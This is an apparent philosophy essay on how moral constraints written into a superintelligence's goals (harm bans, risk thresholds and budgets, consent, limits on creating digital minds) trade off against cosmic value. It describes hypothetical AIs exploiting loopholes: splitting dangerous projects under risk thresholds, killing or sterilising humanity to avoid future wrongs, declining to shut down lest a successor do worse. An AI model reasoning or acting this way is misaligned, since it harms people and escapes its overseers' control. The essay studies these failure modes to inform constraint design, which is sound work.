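A superintelligence could do anything in most of the galaxies it can reach without harming anyone who stayed in the Milky Way. Light can still cover only about 16.5 billion light years, and a round trip has to fit within that same limit. Once the AI has arrived at a galaxy more than 8.25 billion light years away, nothing it does there can ever affect anyone in the Milky Way. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so this is true of roughly 17.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

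But to get there, the AI would have to build and launch its first probe close to people. An absolute constraint that covers indirect harm would forbid the launch, making q 0 everywhere. The AI would lose billions of galaxies in which it couldn't hurt anyone. If the constraint also protects any minds that the AI creates, it would still apply after arrival.

### Leaving some harms out

The obvious remedy is to exclude some kinds of harm from the constraint. A good exclusion would let an AI meant to spare humanity use distant galaxies but still stop it from killing everyone on Earth. MacAskill and Mogensen consider several exclusions but ask only whether each is plausible as a principle for people.

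James Lenman has argued that effects which even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee generally have no bearing on whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it is hard to say what counts as unforeseeable. Suppose an effect is unforeseeable if its probability is below a fixed limit. You are about to press a button that would bring a modest benefit, and the chance that it kills one person is just below the limit. You then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Surely you should reconsider. The limit therefore has to depend on how bad the harm would be, which again requires weighing harms by their probability.

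Lenman could reply that he means effects about which one has no evidence at all, but an AI would seldom be in that position. It might not know who would die because of the 34,000 altered conceptions, but it would know that some people would. If the ban excluded harm to victims the AI cannot identify, the AI could act, but it could also release a poison that killed one person in a thousand at random.

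Another proposal is to exclude harm caused through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator will then buy them from a competitor. This shows that an intermediary doesn't always remove responsibility. It is weaker evidence that the supermarket driver is responsible for a crash a century later, since the arms trader knows what the weapons are for. Either way, the exclusion would be dangerous in an AI, because a very persuasive AI could get people to kill for it.

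Perhaps the chain of causes between an AI's actions and their effects on people is too long for the AI to count as harming them. On Fiona Woollard's account, someone does harm only if every link between their behaviour and the harm is of the right kind. A link that consists in something's absence usually is not. With millions of unknown links, at least one will probably fail this requirement. MacAskill and Mogensen reply by imagining a conjuror's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. If you press the button knowing that a person in the front row will end up dead, you have killed that person, however many mechanisms are involved. This reply seems decisive, and an AI's plans might well resemble the box.

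Richard Yetter Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, considers a suggestion, which he credits to David O'Brien, that the doctrine of double effect could avoid paralysis. The doctrine forbids harm that one intends, or uses as a means, more strictly than harm that one merely foresees. The supermarket driver intends no crashes, so a constraint on intended harm would allow the trip. But the driver racing to save five people from the tide doesn't intend the sixth person's death either, and most deontologists want to forbid that killing. Chappell suspects their intuitions depend mostly on how vivid the victim is. Vividness is a poor reason to give nearby victims special protection if it is a poor reason to ignore distant ones.

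The doctrine of double effect would leave the AI free to act in other galaxies, but it would hardly protect people. An AI that turned the Milky Way into hedonium would need only the matter, and would do the same if everybody had moved out, so it need not intend any deaths. The doctrine also requires the benefits to outweigh the foreseen harm, but a galaxy of hedonium would easily meet that requirement if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Using people's bodies as raw material arguably treats them as a means, but the AI could leave the bodies alone and take the rest of the Earth, which would still kill them.

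Another reply is that an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it. Nobody who owes their existence to a shopping trip would have been better off without it, unless their life is so bad that never existing would have been better. MacAskill and Mogensen note that many deontologists reject this definition of harm. Unruh (2020), for instance, defends an account in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* on which people can be harmed by becoming worse off than they were before. In any case, the people harmed by an altered conception would often have existed anyway, and MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owed their existence to the act. An AI that stayed near people would gain little from waiting, because every new act would affect people who were already alive.

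The most promising exclusion is for acts that are no more likely to harm any particular person than to benefit them, such as driving to the supermarket. One can justify such acts to everybody in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case from Frances Kamm, in which a community considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will not let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients than it would prevent. Everyone is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so it raises everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think running it would be wrong.

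That intuition is less secure than the others, and a version of the problem arises in medicine. Screening healthy people for disease leads to unnecessary treatment for some of them. *"First, do no harm"?*, a paper on the ethics of risk, explores the objection that even an effective screening programme wrongs people by harming some of them. A health service that accepted this objection would have to give up a programme that did more good than harm.

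Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a view that would avoid paralysis. On this view, if an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as estimated beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. D'Alessandro thinks this is the right reply to MacAskill and Mogensen.

It also suits an AI better than the other exclusions. Using a galaxy billions of light years away puts nobody on Earth at greater risk, whereas killing everyone does. But it leaves a loophole, because an AI that cured most diseases could kill one person in 10,000 at random every year and still leave everyone safer than before. On the view Unruh defends, the reason against those killings would then be no stronger than the reason against letting the same number of people die. Designers could close the loophole by judging the cures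 and the killings separately, but the constraint would then again cover many useful acts that slightly raise someone's risk.

It is also unclear whose estimate of the risk should count. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, notes that if we judge principles by people's prospects, irrelevant information about who those people are can become morally significant. If a superintelligence worked out who would die as a result of its plan, its estimate of that person's risk would rise and the plan might become forbidden, so it would have a reason not to find out.

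Even if every exclusion failed, it wouldn't be obvious that the AI should stop acting. Jonathan Bennett imagines an earthquake that throws you on top of somebody who will suffocate unless you move, so that staying still would be doing harm. An AI that already ran hospitals and power stations might likewise do harm by suddenly shutting down. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't completely confident that their argument supports immobility, but they suspect that whatever it does require would be almost as unappealing. An AI that handed its work back to people and then stopped acting would still leave q at 0.

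### Acting for the sake of posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a solution to paralysis that still counts indirect harm. To escape paralysis this way, they write, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity." The paralysis argument compares an act's immediate benefits with its harms over the whole future, so the benefits are bound to look small. But acts that aim to improve the whole future, for example by making human extinction less likely, may be permissible, because their expected benefits are as far-reaching as their harms.

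*Summary*, an outline of the paper by Rhys Southan, says that harming people is permissible only if the benefits outweigh the harms by a very large margin. Few people could meet this condition in everything they did. A superintelligence told to do whatever is morally best would come much closer. If k is 100 and settling other galaxies does a million times as much good as harm, the constraint permits the project and q stays close to 1. Recommending a film is harder to justify, because it also changes who is born but does very little for posterity.

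A constraint weak enough to be outweighed in this way may be too weak to protect anyone. D'Alessandro describes moderate deontology as the view that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting, though not infinitely stronger. It may forbid killing one person to save another but allow killing one to save a million. Häggström's figure for the Milky Way is 10⁴⁵ happy beings, while only about 10¹⁰ people are alive now. Suppose that creating a happy being counts for as much as saving a life, which many deontologists deny. The constraint then stops the AI from killing everyone for the sake of the Milky Way only if k, the weight of harms relative to benefits, is more than 10³⁵. By ordinary standards, even a k of a thousand would be strict.

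Even a k of 10³⁵ would let the AI kill everyone if that were the only way to settle the other galaxies, because there is a billion times as much to gain. Only a k above 10⁴⁴ would forbid this. In general, the AI may cause up to 10⁵⁴/k expected deaths while settling the universe. If the designers want to allow no more than 10,000, they need a k of at least 10⁵⁰.

At that level, the AI is paralysed again if indirect deaths count. An AI that disturbed a billion people's days would cause 10,000 deaths in less than a month by changing who was born, even counting only road accidents and one death per fatal crash. If the constraint also covers suffering among the beings the AI creates, the AI must be sure that the settled universe won't go badly wrong. With a k of 10⁵⁰, a chance of about one in 10⁵⁰ that the universe would be as bad as it was meant to be good would block the project. No agent could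 reasonably be confident that the risk was lower than that. An AI can therefore respect a constraint this strict and still settle the universe only if the constraint leaves out untraceable harm and covers only people.

### What chance of harm an absolute ban allows

An absolute ban removes the need to choose k, since no amount of good can justify breaking it. But it must specify what chance of harm it tolerates. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolutist moral theories in 2006. They asked whether one may kill a skier who threatens several people's lives if one isn't sure the skier intends to. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that every theory that gives some reasons infinite weight over others faces the same difficulty, and that the three natural answers all have serious problems.

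The ban could tolerate no risk of harm at all. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If any chance of innocence also ruled out punishment, no court could convict anyone. D'Alessandro points out that an AI under such a rule could not act at all, because virtually everything it might do has some chance of causing serious harm. This includes acting in the 17.5 billion galaxies calculated to be too far away to affect the Milky Way, because that calculation relies on a theory of cosmic expansion that the AI can't be absolutely certain is true. So q would be 0. Even doing nothing might be forbidden, because it might count as doing harm.

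At the other extreme, the ban could apply only when harm is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the ban would rarely apply. An AI could accept a 99.9999 per cent chance of killing everyone if it expected enough hedonium in return.

The remaining option is a risk threshold between the two. Suppose the AI must never perform an act with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. It performs 10¹² acts, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death. Every act is a thousand times safer than the rule requires, yet the AI should expect to kill 1,000 people, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 10⁴³⁴. Huemer objects that a threshold can allow each of two acts, whether or not one does the other, while forbidding the pair. An AI could exploit this by dividing any dangerous project into steps that each fall below the threshold.

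A threshold also gives no guidance when every option is over the limit. D'Alessandro's example is an AI forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. It must prefer the thousand deaths, so the rule has to take the number of victims into account. Some deontologists, following John Taurek, deny that numbers matter. One proposal in this tradition is to toss a coin weighted by how many people each option would save. D'Alessandro calculates that if the choice were between extinction and losing half the population, this toss would carry a one-in-three chance of extinction.

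### Risk budgets and consent

Designers could limit the total risk of everything the AI does. If the chance that it ever kills anyone must stay below 1 per cent, and it performs 10¹² acts, each may carry a risk of only about 10⁻¹⁴. That is 100,000 times stricter than a limit of one in a billion, and no hospital could operate under it.

Huemer makes a similar point about courts. Even if they convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk over millions of trials will almost certainly exceed it. It is also hard to say whose acts should count towards the total. If all jurors share one limit, the standard of proof rises with each trial. If each has a separate limit, a juror who has already taken a small risk of convicting an innocent person needs stronger evidence the next time.

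Copies of an AI raise the same question. If 20 billion copies each had a 1 per cent chance of killing one person, they would kill 200 million people on average, so they should share one budget. Copies in the most distant galaxies couldn't report how much they had used, so the AI would have to divide the budget in advance. But those copies would need almost none of it, because they couldn't harm anyone in the Milky Way.

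A total budget might therefore sacrifice very little cosmic value. Suppose that launching a probe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and that probes can build copies of themselves when they arrive. The AI could make about 100 launches within the 1 per cent budget, and a single success might eventually be enough to settle everything in reach. This assumes that the budget covers only traceable deaths, since a launch would use up any budget that included altered conceptions. Most of the loss would fall on the people on Earth, who would go without a superhuman doctor because treating billions of patients involves far more risk than a few launches.

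Another option is to cap the risk to each person. Huemer tests this with a soldier who can end a war in three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building of 500 people, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If no individual may face more than a 10 per cent risk, the soldier must not shoot the brother but may destroy a city. An AI under the same cap could kill 800 million people out of eight billion, provided it chose them by lottery. The cap should be far lower than 10 per cent, and it would also need a limit on total deaths.

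Consent would restore much of what people lose under a strict budget. A patient can agree to a risky operation, and that patient bears the risk. Launching probes exposes everybody to risk, so everybody would have to agree. Even if each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.03 per cent. People not yet born cannot agree. The AI could instead ask what people would accept if they were reasonable, but D'Alessandro warns that an AI certain of its own principles might dismiss any disagreement as irrational. It seems best to use consent for medicine and other personal services, and a small fixed budget for projects that put everyone at risk.

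Huemer would rather give up infinite weights. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a chance p of that harm counts with weight p × W, and the paradoxes disappear. But if an AI gives harm a finite weight, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, and a galaxy is a very large benefit. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch published a reply to Jackson and Smith in 2008, and others have followed. D'Alessandro cites Mitchell Barrington's requirements that a good theory forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever the consequences, but let good consequences justify sufficiently small risks. D'Alessandro reports that no theory has yet won wide acceptance.

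### The wording of the ban

Much of the cost depends on how the designers define harm and on what they tell the AI to do about it.

| Wording | Effect near people | Effect in distant galaxies | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do no foreseeable direct harm | Forbids killing people, but may miss roundabout ways of doing it | None | Close to 1 |
| Cause no harm at all | Forbids almost everything, including a launch | The AI never gets there | 0 |
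| Let no harm happen | Forbids standing by, and is impossible to obey fully | Resources go to making people safer | Possibly close to 0 |

Only a ban on foreseeable direct harm is narrow enough to leave the AI free to act wherever there are no people to hurt. The values of q for this ban assume a small tolerance for risk, since with no tolerance even this wording would prevent a launch. The word "direct" is a weakness, because if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar panels and the Earth froze, it might regard the deaths as an indirect result of collecting energy. The designers would have to specify that direct harm includes cutting off sunlight, food or air, and getting someone else to do the killing.

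An order to let no harm happen avoids the paralysis argument, because under it allowing harm is no better than causing it. But nobody can prevent every harm, so the AI would presumably try to minimise harm. It could always spend more resources on making people slightly safer, and it might restrict their freedom to stop them from hurting themselves. It would also have a reason to make sure there were no people, since people who don't exist can't be harmed.

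D'Alessandro finds a similar danger in a much more modest-sounding rule, that each agent should ensure that it doesn't kill innocent people. "Ensure" could mean that the AI should minimise the number of wrongs it will ever commit. Suppose it thinks that creating new beings is wrong, as some versions of the harm-benefit asymmetry imply, and expects people to make it help create 10²³ of them or more. It might then kill all 10¹⁰ people alive to prevent this. If "ensure" instead means that the AI must minimise its future wrongs without committing any in the process, it would not be allowed to kill them, but it could still persuade people to stop having children, and perhaps sterilise them painlessly.

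D'Alessandro argues that an AI with such scruples might not simply switch itself off, because its developers would probably replace it with a more compliant version, and it might feel responsible for what its successor did. The danger depends on several assumptions about how the AI thinks, and the designers could avoid much of it by forbidding the AI to kill anyone now, whatever it expects to do later. Such a rule gives the AI no reason to kill people to prevent its own future wrongs.

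## Could moral limits rule out the best use of every galaxy?

A ban on killing people restricts nothing in a galaxy where nobody lives. If designers word the ban well enough that it doesn't paralyze the AI, they can protect humanity and still leave the AI almost the whole reachable universe. But some moral limits restrict what anyone may make or do anywhere. If it is wrong to create a mind that cannot agree beforehand to exist, it is also wrong ten billion light years away. A limit like that lowers q, the value-efficiency of resources outside the human domain, in all 20 billion galaxies.

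If the best use the limit still allows is 90 per cent as good as the best use, and nothing else goes wrong, retained value is 0.9. The loss equals what two billion galaxies could have produced, while setting aside the Milky Way for people loses what one could have produced. If the best permitted use is only 1 per cent as good, retained value is 0.01. Taking the Milky Way from people and putting it to that permitted use would then add just one part in two trillion of the achievable value, whereas lifting the limit in one galaxy out of every hundred would nearly double what the AI achieves.

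### How unevenly value is spread

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They expect this value per unit, or value-efficiency, to be fat-tailed, so extreme values are rare, but much more common than under a bell curve.

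Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence is mostly analogy. Wealth, city size, citations of scientific papers and the popularity of creative works all have fat tails, and the good that health programmes do per dollar seems to as well. They also quote people about extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of his life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating. In a preliminary survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

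This is weak support for a claim about galaxies. Cities and fortunes grow partly because large ones attract more people and money, but how good different minds can be need not depend on a similar process. The survey asked people how many times stronger one remembered feeling was than another, though they have no unit for measuring feelings, and "twice" is a natural answer when one was clearly stronger. It also measured intensity, not value per unit of energy.

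Moorhouse and MacAskill add that anyone unsure whether the tail is fat should expect a fat tail on average, because nearly all the extreme values come from the possibility that it is. This is correct, but it doesn't imply that a limit would probably destroy almost all the value. If q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.01, its expected value is 0.455.

Their claim also differs from the one that matters here. Theirs is about how good a typical use of resources would be if nobody tried very hard to find the best, whereas a superintelligence would search for the best use that the limit allows. Suppose there are 10³⁰ possible designs, and only one in a billion comes within 10 per cent of the best. There would still be 10²¹ of these near-best designs, and a limit would have to exclude every one to push q below 0.9.

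The Pareto distribution, a standard model of a fat tail, gives some idea of the range. In this model, the share of designs at least x times as good as some baseline is x^(−α). A smaller α means a fatter tail. The table gives typical results when there are very many designs and the limit excludes them at random.

| α | Second-best design, compared with the best | Best design left if the limit allows 1 in 100 | Best design left if it allows 1 in a million |
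|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 71% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 87% | 40% | 6% |
| 10 | 93% | 63% | 25% |

Taken at face value, the survey answers fit an α of 1 or slightly less, which is the most alarming row. But a unit of energy can power only so much computation, so the tail must end somewhere, and many designs may be nearly as valuable as the maximum. A moral limit also wouldn't exclude designs at random. It might allow all the best ones, or it might exclude exactly those, as a rule against extreme bliss would if hedonism were true.

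### Minds that get more out of a galaxy

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) offers better evidence of a large gap because it explains where the gap would come from. It uses "super-beneficiary" to mean a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and it describes nine ways digital minds could become one.

One is a low cost of living. In their example, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds going for a year. That is 120 times as much life from the same energy. If the figure were right, a rule that allowed only biological people would hold q below 0.01, even if a digital life were no better than a human one. (They give it as an illustration, not an estimate.)

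Digital lives might also be happier. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore tend to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst pains and didn't fade through boredom and tolerance, as human enjoyment does. Shulman and Bostrom admit that pleasure beyond the human range is more speculative.

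Other theories of wellbeing have similar implications. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, an AI could make minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. If it includes achievement or moral virtue, digital minds could pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring and never do anything wrong. It would also be a coincidence if human-sized minds were optimal. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs as minds get bigger, the best use is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, the best use is a few giant ones.

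So there is a good case that the best use of a galaxy looks very unlike human life, though nobody knows by what factor it is better. Common norms, which grew up around creatures who reproduce slowly and need a lot, could easily exclude it. From a simple utilitarian standpoint, Shulman and Bostrom write, people ought to hand over everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They mention an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar that this is a reason for humans to oppose the creation of such beings in the first place, since once they exist their claims may override ours. (Rapid copying would strengthen those claims.)

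Agar's conclusion would sacrifice a very large share of the achievable value if it applied to the whole universe. But his reason is the harm to humans, and about 17.5 billion of the 20 billion galaxies are too far away for anything the AI does there to affect the Milky Way. A limit that applied only where the AI could harm humans would leave the AI free to use those galaxies and keep q above 0.87.

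Some philosophers go further and deny that we have any moral reason to create happy beings. Jan Narveson's slogan is that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Most people would prefer a weaker version that gives existing people extra weight, and that need not stop the AI from using distant galaxies.

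Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and from an ordinary human perspective it might be over 90 per cent as desirable as humans keeping everything. Two million galaxies make up 0.01 per cent of the reachable universe, so giving people that many would lose far less value than letting them keep one galaxy and forbidding super-beneficiaries in the rest.

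Some limits that apply everywhere sacrifice little value. Shulman and Bostrom want measures against the efficient production of misery, and an AI trying to fill the universe with good lives loses almost nothing by never creating terrible ones.

### Creation without consent

In a 1999 article on "wrongful life", the name for lawsuits in which children seek damages for having been born, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that having a child always imposes harm without consent. A rescuer may justifiably break an unconscious person's arm to save them from drowning. But in Shiffrin's example, a rich man gives gold bars to islanders by dropping them from a plane, because he has no way to ask whether they want any, and one bar breaks someone's arm. The victim may be better off overall, yet the rich man seems to owe an apology and compensation, because he was conferring a benefit rather than preventing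 a greater harm. Shiffrin's argument puts parents in the rich man's position, because life brings pain, grief and death, and a child who is never conceived is not in any danger. She concluded that procreation is morally problematic, though not that it is always wrong.

Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, surveys the replies. Some critics reject the principle that one may not harm people without their consent merely to benefit them. Others say that parents may act paternalistically or presume consent, or that they can make up for the harm by caring for the child well. Magnusson finds all of these replies weaker than they look. *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* likewise defends Shiffrin against the reply that children would have agreed if anyone could have asked them. Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, suggests that parents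 can consent on the child's behalf, as they do for medical treatment. If an AI could do the same for the minds it creates, it could permit itself to create as many as it liked, and such consent would seem to protect no one.

Shiffrin's argument might not restrict a superintelligence much, though, because it depends on harm. Hedonium feels no pain and has no desires that could be frustrated. If the AI can create minds that never suffer, it can benefit them without harming them.

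A stricter rule, that creating anyone without their consent is wrong even if it doesn't harm them, would exclude every new mind. The AI could then use its galaxies only for people who already exist, who could agree to live longer or think faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, so an existing person who became digital might fit thousands of years of experience into a single year. They also note that it is unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, the rule may have a loophole, because a single volunteer could consent to fill the universe with copies. Otherwise, most galaxies would probably go to waste.

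Lang argues that Shiffrin's reasoning succeeds for sentient AI but not for human children. Parents can reasonably expect their child to endorse having been created, without being deluded, but we cannot expect this of an AI. A superintelligence might predict the attitudes of the minds it designed much better than we could, so this reason for caution might not apply to it. But hedonium cannot reflect, so it could not endorse anything. If later endorsement were a condition of creating a mind, the AI would have to put back the memory, language and self-awareness that Bostrom imagines it removing to save resources. On a purely hedonistic view, that could lose most of the achievable value.

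### Owning, deleting and copying minds

Companies own, copy and delete software as they please, and Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people will treat digital minds the same way. They suggest that owning a being with moral status might be wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If death is also bad in itself, switching off digital minds could do harm on an enormous scale. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that anyone is now allowed to create sentient software, own it and treat it however they want. The essay calls on governments to regulate this and says it may be best never to create such beings.

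A superintelligence would lose very little value by following a rule against owning minds, because it can fill a galaxy with hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible) that nobody owns. Someone who thinks that complete control over a being amounts to ownership would still object, because hedonium cannot run its own affairs.

A ban on deletion would also sacrifice fairly little value if the best lives can be long. Shulman and Bostrom fear that economic pressure would lead to frequent deletion, since a company could instantly replace an outdated mind with the newest edition. An AI that only wanted its minds to be happy would not face that pressure, and if their pleasure never faded, an old mind would be as good as a new one. The ban would sacrifice a lot of value if the best use of resources consists of very brief experiences. A ban without exceptions would be absurd, because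 the stars will burn out and every mind will stop eventually, so the AI could obey only by never creating any minds.

Limits on copying are more of a threat, since on a linear view the best future consists of as many copies as possible of whatever works best. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this to avoid bankrupting the welfare system, perhaps by requiring parents to deposit enough money to meet the child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. An AI that provided for every mind it made could satisfy the deposit requirement in any galaxy, but a fixed number of permits would leave most galaxies empty even though no welfare system was at risk.

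If the objection is to exact duplicates, the AI could make each mind slightly different. This loses little value as long as many designs are nearly as good as the best one.

### Beings designed to serve

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2025 that creating willing servants with moral status would violate their autonomy. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them endanger humanity. If the superintelligence itself merits moral consideration, a strict rule against designing beings to serve might forbid anyone to build it with a goal they chose, including either of Bostrom's moral targets. Someone else would then have to settle the other galaxies.

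Once the AI exists, the rule has less effect on q, because hedonium serves nobody and the machines that mine asteroids and build computers can presumably work without feeling anything. The rule would lower q substantially if useful intelligence always came with sentience, and nobody knows whether it does.

It would also rule out one way of protecting people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who are motivated to uphold the rules that safeguard humans. They think this could be defensible, especially if the minds approved of it, but they ask whether engineering that approval is objectionable. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, yet many people would be uneasy about altering a child's genes to ensure it. MacAskill warns in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that people will train digital beings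 to endorse their situation, whatever their actual condition. Such approval is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair, although a mind with a good life and an engineered liking for humans may have little reason to complain.

### Unfamiliar goods and untouched worlds

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or likely to cause disorder. MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries, because he says these drugs are arguably the best goods that money can buy from a hedonist's perspective. The comparison is loose, because governments justify such laws largely by the harm that drugs do, and an AI could presumably produce bliss without addiction or illness. But people might still forbid a universe of hedonium simply because they find it repulsive.

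One existing proposal comes close to banning one kind of good. The website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, carries a declaration of "pro-human" principles. It includes a rule that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood." In the institute's announcement of the declaration, Hardin (2026) describes a coalition that includes faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive campaigners.

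The declaration is about the AI that companies are building now. If its rule on personhood permanently bound a superintelligence, the AI could not create digital scholars, friends or artists. But it could make as much hedonium as it liked, because hedonium has no language, memory or plans and so might not deserve personhood. The rule would lose little value if only pleasure mattered, but a great deal if knowledge and friendship did. The AI might create biological people instead, though each life would take far more resources. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Anyone who accepts this needs some further reason to allow biological people but forbid their digital equivalents.

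The most sweeping limit is to leave other worlds alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as an eternal nature preserve. Others would see this as a waste of nearly everything, because they think a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock. If the wilderness has no value, q is 0 wherever the limit applies.

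Milder limits need not sacrifice so much value. The Sun contains more than 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass and supplies nearly all its energy. If other systems are similar and the AI can get building materials from their stars, it could leave every planet untouched and lose very little, though it would have to let through enough light to keep the planets as they were. A rule that protected only worlds with native life might sacrifice even less, depending on how common life is. MacAskill thinks environmentalists and utilitarians could strike a deal in which environmentalists control the Earth and utilitarians spread joy in distant galaxies. That would satisfy people who care about the Earth in particular, but people who think it is wrong to disturb any planet would still object.

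### Whether forbidden value is lost

So far, everything that a limit excludes has counted as lost value. Someone who believes in the limit can fairly object that an option the AI was never permitted to take is not a loss. Suppose it really is wrong to create minds without their consent. A surgeon who refuses to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others has not wasted an opportunity, because a decent surgeon never had that option. Similarly, the AI never had the option of filling the universe with minds who didn't consent. The best future it can achieve is the best one it is permitted to bring about. If it does so, it has achieved all the achievable value, and q is 1.

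How much of this we should accept depends on why the limit is true. It may be true because the forbidden thing has no value. If pleasure is worthless without a self to enjoy it, a universe of hedonium belongs near the bottom of any correct scale of value, and forbidding it loses nothing. But something can also be good yet wrong to produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this when they point out that a moral view can rank all outcomes without always recommending the best one.

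We can tell these apart by asking whether the same outcome would be good news if it came about without anyone doing wrong. Suppose astronomers found a distant galaxy that natural processes had filled with blissful minds, none of whom had agreed to exist. Someone whose only objection is to creating people without consent could be delighted, because they think the minds are good and only making them is wrong. Someone who values untouched nature might also welcome the galaxy, but would be dismayed to learn that somebody had converted it from wilderness.

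If the best use of the galaxies would be good but wrong to bring about, there are two correct answers to how much is lost by forgoing it. Suppose the best permitted alternative is 1 per cent as good. Judged by impartial value, which counts how well everyone fares no matter who brought it about, 99 per cent of the achievable value is gone. But by the standard that governs what the AI should do, the AI acted rightly and lost nothing, because it did the best it was allowed to do.

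This defence works only if the moral limit is correct. People who sincerely believed music was evil could say that a universe without it had lost nothing, but they would be wrong. If the limit is a mistake, 99 per cent of the achievable value is lost by both standards.

An AI with the moral rightness target would try to find out which moral limits are true. If it succeeded, it would obey the true ones without being told to, so writing a limit into its goal could only do harm, by making the AI obey a false one. Under the moral permissibility target, the AI might obey a limit that morality doesn't impose, simply because humanity's extrapolated volition preferred a universe without digital minds.

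If designers don't trust the AI to get morality right, they may build in a moral limit as insurance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the limit is true, and a 10% chance that the AI would overlook it if it were. Suppose also that breaking a true limit would make the future as bad as the best future is good, giving it a value of −1 rather than 1. Building in the limit then avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.1. But if the limit is false and leaves q at 0.01, it sacrifices 0.99 of the value, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.5. With these probabilities, the limit is worth building in only if breaking a true one would be at least about nine times as bad as the best future is good. This calculation puts rival moral views on a single scale, which is disputed. A preserve for humanity is also insurance, but it sacrifices far less, at one part in 20 billion.

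The essay on artificial sentience recommends at least waiting before anyone creates such beings. A temporary limit would give the AI, or the people advising it, time to find out whether a permanent one is right. If they then lifted it, q would recover, and the only loss would be the value missed during the delay.

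## Could humanity come to claim most of the reachable universe?

Bostrom's preserve is a single galaxy only because he chose that size. People might want a say in how the AI uses the other galaxies. Their population might outgrow one galaxy, or they might turn out to own all the galaxies already. Any of these could raise s, the human share of resources, from one part in 20 billion towards 1.

The loss depends as much on how well people use their galaxies as on how many they control. If nothing else goes wrong, retained value is 1 − s(1 − h), where s is the share of resources that people control and h is the value-efficiency of those resources. If people used their galaxies 90 per cent as well as possible, they could control every reachable galaxy and retained value would still be 0.9. If h were 0.01, retained value would fall below half once people controlled 51 per cent.

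### What people would want done with distant galaxies

If morality permits a great deal, the moral permissibility target lets humanity's extrapolated volition determine what happens in every galaxy, including those no human will ever see, so s is in effect 1 from the start.

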